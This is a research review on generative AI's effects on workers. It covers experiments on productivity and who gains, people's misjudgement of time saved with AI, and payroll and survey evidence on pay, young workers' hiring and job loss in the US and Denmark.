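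*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which product managers and designers worked on the same design tasks. AI cut the time by 20% overall, mostly because of gains among product managers. The saving among designers was not statistically significant. AI seems to have helped most with work outside people's own specialism. That fits the call-centre results, but product managers are hardly a disadvantaged group, so being less skilled at a task is not the same as having a worse job.

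### Creativity and checking the output

AI users in the American Job Quality Study report gains in both speed and creativity, but there is less experimental evidence on creativity. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, ran a field experiment at a technology consulting firm in China. AI made employees more creative only if they had strong metacognitive strategies, according to MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works. Rice Business describes these as mental habits such as planning a task, tracking progress and changing tactics. For example, an employee with these habits might notice that a chatbot's ten slogans are all versions of one idea and start again with a different question, while a colleague without them might use the first slogan.

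Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found something similar when they randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers out of the AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results less unequal, so teaching can probably close some of the gap. This supports Jobs for the Future's case for training.

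Nobody has shown whether these habits are more common among people in quality jobs. They might be, since people who plan and check their work may get better jobs. A quality job is also supposed to allow enough time and freedom for them, and a worker with four minutes per customer can't do much planning. Either way, a survey in which most users say AI makes them more creative could include many people whose creativity it doesn't improve.

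### The same task at different levels of education

Most workplace experiments compare people an employer has already selected for the same job, which leaves out most of the differences that matter for inequality. To avoid this, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, in late 2025 and gave a random group of them an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone received the same fictional email from a boss about a business problem. They had to work through several sources of information and write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

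The comparison was between people who had completed more than half of a degree beyond high school and people who had completed less than half of one or had no more than a high school diploma.

| Score in standard deviations | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 |
| Lead of the more educated without AI | | 0.548 |
| Lead of the more educated with AI | | 0.139 |

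AI closed three-quarters of the gap. The rest apparently remained because the more educated participants used the assistant a little better, for example by writing more detailed instructions.

Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. But much of the education gap returned, with the more educated AI users now 0.200 standard deviations ahead of the less educated ones. Heavy use of the assistant was associated with good replies even among people who put in little effort. Good answers afterwards, however, depended on combining heavy use with sustained work on the task. A less educated worker with AI can therefore write nearly as good a reply as a graduate and still understand the problem less well, which would matter in a job where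 they have to answer questions about it later.

### Measured speed and reported speed

The strongest reason to doubt self-reported gains in speed comes from an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

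A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmer would have guessed 80. The slowdown is calculated from hours the programmers logged themselves. Although they could record how long a task took, they could not judge how long it would have taken without AI.

We can't conclude much about other workers from the slowdown itself. The study covered only sixteen people, who knew their large, demanding projects unusually well, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere. The misjudgement is more worrying, because there is no obvious reason why office workers would be better than experienced programmers at estimating how long their work takes. Specialists in economics and machine learning also got it wrong, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

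People misjudge everyday tasks as well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people using short tasks such as sums, spell-checking and answering simple questions. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and other groups did them with or without a chatbot.

| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
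| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier tasks AI made people about ten seconds slower. People estimated their time working alone nearly correctly but misjudged their time with AI, about half of which they spent writing the prompt.

The Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey both ask workers how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. People seem able to estimate this reasonably well for short, familiar tasks, but may not for long, unusual ones like those in METR's trial. The questions also rely on workers remembering the time they spent on prompts and corrections, which Yu's participants failed to anticipate.

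A companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), suggests why people get this wrong. Yu and colleagues found no overall difference in speed between people working with and without a chatbot, but those with one rated their mental effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Workers may think they are faster because the work feels easier. Less effort is still a benefit, since most people would be glad of a less tiring job, but an employer who raises targets because workers report saving time would be relying on savings that didn't occur.

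Surveys may be wrong about who gains more from AI, as well as about the size of the gains, if some people overestimate its benefits by a greater proportion than others. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues told some people to use AI for two tasks and others to work without it. The first group then chose AI for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% for the second, and was more inclined to think AI was faster, though on average it wasn't. If regular use at work has the same effect, weekly users will overestimate the benefits most. Weekly users are more common in quality jobs, so surveys would make the gains look more uneven than they are. However, the experiment lasted only one sitting, so it is weak evidence about the effects of regular use.

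### What newer models change

The slowdown METR found in its first trial is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
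| 47 new recruits, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include zero, and METR itself calls the data unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably deterred others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment still randomised which of the submitted tasks people could use AI for, but participants chose which tasks to submit. METR thinks the resulting selection bias made AI look less useful than it was.

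The true speed-up is therefore likely to be larger than these estimates. Together with the results from Microsoft, this makes it reasonable to believe most programmers who said in 2026 that AI made them faster, though not necessarily their estimates of how much faster. In a survey of 349 technical workers early that year, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected such a gap because AI makes it easy to do extra work of little value, such as building an interactive chart when a plain table would do.

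METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking their answers were more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected. METR (2026) estimated time savings from records of seven technical employees' work with Claude Code, and the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on tasks where they used it. The researcher regarded this as a rough upper limit and thought the true increase in productivity was much lower, partly because people choose AI for the tasks it does best.

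Microsoft's 24% is far below a threefold speed-up. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different people and measure different things, and engineers spend much of their week on work other than writing code. But survey respondents who say AI makes them much faster could easily be describing the hour of the week when it helped them most.

The share of users in the American Job Quality Study who report working faster with AI is therefore fair evidence that they find it helpful, but poor evidence of how much time they save. With recent tools, many of them are probably right that they work faster. Most of the experiments with clear results on who gains used models from 2024 or earlier, or GPT-4.1, all of which are well behind current ones. Better models could help novices more by doing more of the task for them. They could also help experts more, if the hard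 part becomes deciding what to ask for and noticing when the result is wrong. The gains at both the junior and senior ends of Microsoft's career ladder suggest that both may be happening.

### Narrowing within jobs, widening between them

AI can narrow the gap between workers in one job and still widen the gap between that job and another. For example, consider three workers at a hypothetical hospital, two of them in the claims office, which uses AI.

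| Worker | Output per hour before AI | Output per hour after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced claims handler | $40 | $41 |
| New claims handler | $30 | $35 |
| Cleaner | $20 | $20 |

Within the office, the gap falls from $10 to $6, but the average claims handler's lead over the cleaner grows from $15 to $18. An experiment in the claims office would show only the first change, because it would not include the cleaner.

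The relative size of the two effects across the whole workforce depends on how many people use AI in each kind of job and how much each user gains. Based on the study's published shares, an estimated 36% of people in quality jobs use AI weekly, compared with 23% of people in other jobs. If every weekly user saved an hour a week, the average saving would be 21.6 minutes per worker in quality jobs and 13.8 minutes in other jobs, ignoring occasional users. To match the average in quality jobs, weekly users in other jobs would each have to save about 94 minutes, or 1.57 times as much as users in quality jobs (36 divided by 23). Counting occasional users in full would lower this ratio only slightly, to about 1.53.

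Several studies found ratios around that level or well above it.

| Study | Gain for those who started behind or were newer | Gain for the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | 30% to 34% more issues resolved an hour | Little | Very high |
| Microsoft developers (Cui and colleagues) | 39% more pull requests | 13% more | 3.0 |
| Boston Consulting Group, as summarised by Cruces and colleagues | 43% better performance | 17% better | 2.5 |
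| Business task in Argentina (Cruces and colleagues) | 1.242 standard deviations | 0.834 | 1.5 |

The first three ratios overstate the relative gains of people who started behind, because the same percentage gain is smaller in absolute terms on a lower starting point. If one worker produces $30 an hour and another $50, the first needs a percentage gain 1.67 times as large to add the same number of dollars. To make up for lower use of AI as well, the ratio would have to be about 2.6. The consultants' ratio would fall just short of that, and the developers' would exceed it only on an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

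More seriously, these are differences between colleagues. A new programmer at Microsoft is less skilled than an experienced one, but most likely has a quality job or will soon have one. Weekly users without quality jobs lack them because of problems like low pay or unpredictable hours, and nothing in the study suggests that they are worse at their work. Some may be experts in badly paid occupations, who would gain as little from AI as the experts in the call centre did.

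The experiment in Argentina comes closest to the right comparison, since it includes people who would not normally hold the same job. Its ratio of 1.49 is just short of 1.57, and the two are practically equal given the uncertainty in both. If 36% of the more educated group and 23% of the less educated group used AI, with the gains that Cruces and colleagues measured, the average gain would be 0.300 standard deviations for the more educated and 0.286 for the less educated. The gap between the groups would widen very slightly, from 0.548 to 0.563, instead of narrowing by a large amount, because fewer of the less educated would be using AI.

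Actual differences in use by education are wider than that. In the Federal Reserve's survey, at least 34% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used generative AI in the past month, compared with at most 20% of those without one. At those rates, the two groups would have the same average gain only if users without degrees gained at least 1.7 times as much as users with degrees, a higher ratio than in Argentina.

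Survey evidence on individual gains is also discouraging. Users with less education would have to gain considerably more than graduates, but in the Northeastern survey they were less likely to say that AI saved them an hour or more a week. These answers are self-reports, with all the problems METR found. They don't conflict with the Argentine experiment, because everyone in it did the same office task, while the people in the survey did their own jobs. A shop supervisor who uses AI to write the weekly rota, for example, can't save many hours on it.

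Most of this evidence comes from customer support, programming, consulting and business writing, which are all done at a screen and produce output that researchers can count or grade. None of it covers retail or warehousing, where only about a quarter of employees have quality jobs. The main exception to the office setting is the study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which the weaker performers did worse with AI. A ratio of 1.57 is therefore plausible among people who do similar desk work, but there is no good evidence for it across the whole workforce, and it seems unlikely there.

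The ratio would matter much less if more people outside quality jobs used AI. When an employer gives everyone in a job the same tool, the workers with the greatest need for it often use it more. At Alibaba, agents in the lowest fifth used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. If 36% of each education group had used AI in the Argentine example, the gap would have fallen from 0.548 to about 0.40 without any change in how much each user gained. Employers of cleaners or warehouse pickers, though, would first have to find a useful task for the tool.

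## Whether the gains reach pay and employment

Working faster leaves a worker better off only if it brings higher pay, an easier day or a safer job. Experiments with AI tools measure finished tasks, and the American Job Quality Study has included questions about AI only once, so neither can show whether workers get these benefits. Payroll and tax records are better evidence because they cover the same workers for years and don't rely on anyone's memory. So far they show almost no change in the pay of people who use AI. They also show employers hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI is most useful, though economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

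### Users' pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared people who use AI chatbots with similar people who don't, to see whether they have fared differently since ChatGPT launched. A first version appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The workers were in 11 occupations suited to chatbots, including teachers, accountants, office clerks, journalists and software developers. The researchers then linked the responses to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours.

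Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose chatbot users earned 5% more than non-users in the same occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and still earn 5% more two years later. The estimated effect is zero because the gap existed before the chatbot and hasn't changed.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and users without such encouragement earned about 4% more than those same non-users. Both gaps existed before chatbots arrived. Since then, users' earnings and hours have not measurably changed relative to non-users', and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no measurable effect among people who use chatbots daily, people who started in the first year, or people who say they save more than an hour a day.

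A survey taken only in 2024 would have shown that chatbot users earn more, which could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbots. The 20-point gap in quality jobs between weekly AI users and non-users comes from the same kind of one-time survey. The Danish result doesn't prove that selection explains the American gap, but if American users were also better paid before they took up AI, that would account for part of it.

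The 2% limit rules out a large pay rise but not a small one. US workers who used generative AI in the past week save about 5.5% of their hours, by their own estimate. If Danish users saved as much and all of it went into pay, the rise would be visible in the pay records. If employers passed on a fifth of the savings, pay would rise by about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. The result for people who report saving over an hour a day is stronger evidence, because that is more than 12% of an eight-hour day.

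In the 2024 survey, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average perceived effect was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer, or about a tenth of the percentage of time users said they saved. If they overestimated the time saved, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the real saving was smaller and a larger share of it reached their pay.

It is unclear why pay stayed flat. Rigid pay rules can't be the whole reason, because pay didn't rise for software developers in Denmark, who negotiate individually, or for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept the same wage because a chatbot makes their job more pleasant. Employers may also be unwilling to reward the use of a tool they haven't endorsed, though workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use did no better.

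The comparison would miss any change that affected users and non-users alike, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations together kept a stable share of Danish hours and earnings, about 20%. A more serious limit is that the records end in December 2024, and the tools were chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, rather than the coding agents that Microsoft's engineers were using in 2026. More capable tools could raise or lower pay by more.

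### Moving to a better occupation

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the hours they worked in their latest occupation rose more than non-users' did, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. Users who switched moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This is the best sign in these records that AI can help someone into a better job.

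The 12 points are less impressive than they look because the comparison group is everyone else who had a job at both dates, and most of them presumably stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because the new one pays more, whether or not they use a chatbot. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

The survey did not record exactly when people started using chatbots, so it is also unclear whether they did so before or after changing occupation. Someone new to IT support may have got the job with a chatbot's help, or may use one because there is so much to learn. Two findings suggest that chatbots help people move. Users were not changing occupation more than others before ChatGPT, and chatbot use is not linked to moving among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal study. Either way, too few people switched to raise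 users' average earnings.

### Where the saved time went

Most Danish workers who used AI (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the tasks they had sped up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time.

In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them or trained people to use them, about 18% of users had also taken on tasks that did not exist before. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work is checking the output or dealing with ethics and compliance. The rest includes drafting text and fitting chatbots into existing systems. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to say that the tools improved their job satisfaction.

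AI can also add work for people who don't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. These teachers have the extra work without any of the gains in speed, and a survey that asks only users about AI's effects would miss them.

### Pay in the United States

US payroll data don't show who uses AI, so researchers compare occupations by their exposure to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP, which also supports their lab at Stanford. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the latest revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

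Base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, inflation-adjusted base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so the records could miss gains among the highest earners.

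Other US studies disagree on whether AI helps or hurts pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude most. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

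If Edlich and Slok are right, AI is making pay more unequal among the people whose jobs it affects most. Their findings call for caution because they work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their estimates are very large. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, so their percentages seem to describe how far pay has fallen behind rather than a slightly slower rise. A loss that large should show up in payroll records, though 5.8 million workers may be too small a group to affect ADP's broad categories noticeably. Until another team finds the same thing, a small average effect on US pay seems more likely than a large rise or fall.

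### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment has changed more than pay, but mainly for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

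Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. There is also no sign of general job losses, since employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

The gap comes from hiring. Young people have a harder time getting a first job in an exposed occupation, but employers are not dismissing more of those who already have one. Young workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others.

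Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Remote work is another, since it may make employers less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for both, and for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Adjustment | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed |
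|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of graduates | 9 points lower |
| All of these | 8 points lower |

The reply on interest rates is good but not conclusive. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts instead of payroll records, found that remote work does account for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring.

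Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the estimate. With all the adjustments, the remaining eight points could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI may affect employment partly through education, because chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. If so, adjusting for education removes some of AI's real effect. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

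Many employers also hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting for it since. Leaving out technology firms makes the estimate only slightly smaller, and leaving out computing jobs hardly changes it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30. A simple correction would have ended after a drop of about 13 points, which suggests that something else contributed. But the drop began more than two years before ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must have started it. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) similarly judges that new research on graduates strengthens the case for AI's role without ruling out the correction in technology hiring.

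The most specific evidence that AI affects employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of chats with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not the second, a pattern that interest rates would not obviously produce.

The 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In a Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about two points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and could be due to chance. The sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both.

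The Danish evidence is the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations there, but it fell no more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, or less than a quarter. But firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, even if they had not adopted it, and the American gap has widened since the Danish data ended. AI probably explains some of the American shortfall by now, but how much is uncertain.

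### Women's jobs and missing office jobs

Two analyses from late 2026 cover a wider range of workers but provide little evidence about cause. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Smith (2026) compared average employment from 2017 to 2019 with that from January 2023 to June 2026.

| AI exposure score | Men's employment | Women's employment | All |
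|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

Women's employment barely changed at either level of exposure. The gap comes from strong growth in men's employment in exposed occupations, so the figures don't show that women are losing jobs to AI. Employment also grew more in exposed occupations overall, which is hard to reconcile with large job losses.

Smith's baseline ends about three years before ChatGPT, so the comparison includes changes that chatbots can't have caused. Men and women in exposed occupations also do different work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that men in the most exposed group are more concentrated in technical jobs such as software development. According to Smith, workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the gap, which might reflect a long decline in clerical work. Whatever its cause, the difference is worth tracking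 because women were already less likely than men to have quality jobs.

The second analysis is a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not layoffs.

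The size of such a shortfall depends on the trend it is measured against and the jobs it includes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) estimated it at 2.3 million, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. That period starts just after a financial crisis, when employment was low, so it probably gives a steeper trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimated 3 million for a group of office industries, or 2 million on a cautious reading. All three estimates put office employment below its earlier trend, but a trend line can't show why.

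The Burning Glass researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed to the decline. The report's subtitle is less cautious: "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". The decline began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have reorganised their offices around it.

The report's figures on job adverts are better evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of adverts, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The drop is small and may have other causes, because industries that use AI differ from others in many ways, but it fits the Stanford results on young workers.

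### Benefit and risk for people in quality jobs

Weekly AI users tend to work in occupations exposed to AI, so the people who work faster with it may also have less secure jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The question covers all technology, but AI is the most likely reason for such a quick rise.

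Far fewer people say they have actually lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to poll 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI.

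On these answers, three times as many workers have moved up because of AI as have lost a job to it. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost one and not found another. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time. Even if every unemployed person had lost their last job to AI, which is very unlikely, about 7% of the labour force would have lost a job to it, not counting people who had given up looking.

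Dixon's question about losing a job also doesn't capture reduced hiring, which is how AI seems most likely to do harm. A graduate who couldn't get hired as a junior analyst hasn't lost a job, and can't know whether AI was the reason. Answers about promotions, in contrast, may overstate AI's benefits, because people may credit it with promotions they would have received anyway. The respondents also chose to join YouGov's online panel, so they may differ from other workers.

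A small raise is worth having only if any added risk of losing the job is also small. A hypothetical worker who earns $70,000 and gets a 1% raise thanks to AI gains $700 a year. If losing the job would cost half a year's pay, or $35,000, an extra two-percentage-point chance of losing it each year would cancel the gain. The payroll records don't show that much added risk for people already in exposed jobs, but they don't show a 1% raise either.

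The American Job Quality Study already counts some of this insecurity, because its financial dimension includes workers' confidence in keeping their job. If the new claims software made Dana, the invented hospital claims worker, doubt that the job would last, and this lowered the financial score from high to medium, Dana would no longer have a quality job, even with the same pay, hours and colleagues. So any worries about AI among the 52% of weekly users who hold quality jobs were not enough to disqualify their jobs in early 2026.

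Slower hiring could also hurt people who keep their jobs. Peck reports that unemployment and layoffs are low but hiring is down, and that many employers want to see whether they can do more with fewer workers. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who argues that plentiful jobs let workers demand better wages and conditions. An accountant who can't easily find another job has less power to refuse a higher target or an unpredictable schedule, so their current job could stop being a quality job even if they stay with the same employer.

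For now, though, experienced people in occupations exposed to AI seem to be in the best position. Employers are keeping them on, and AI makes at least some of their work quicker or less tiring. The harm so far appears to fall mostly on people trying to enter these occupations, who are young and already less likely to have a quality job.

Some of those people may be among the study's non-users. A graduate who would have become a junior analyst and used AI every week might now work in a shop, and count as a non-user without a quality job. AI would have lowered the share of non-users with quality jobs without improving anyone's job. The effect on the 20-point gap would be small. If the whole shortfall in the Stanford data applied nationally and every missing young worker had taken such a job, they would be fewer than 12 in every 1,000 workers, and would have lowered the non-users' 32% share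 by less than a percentage point.
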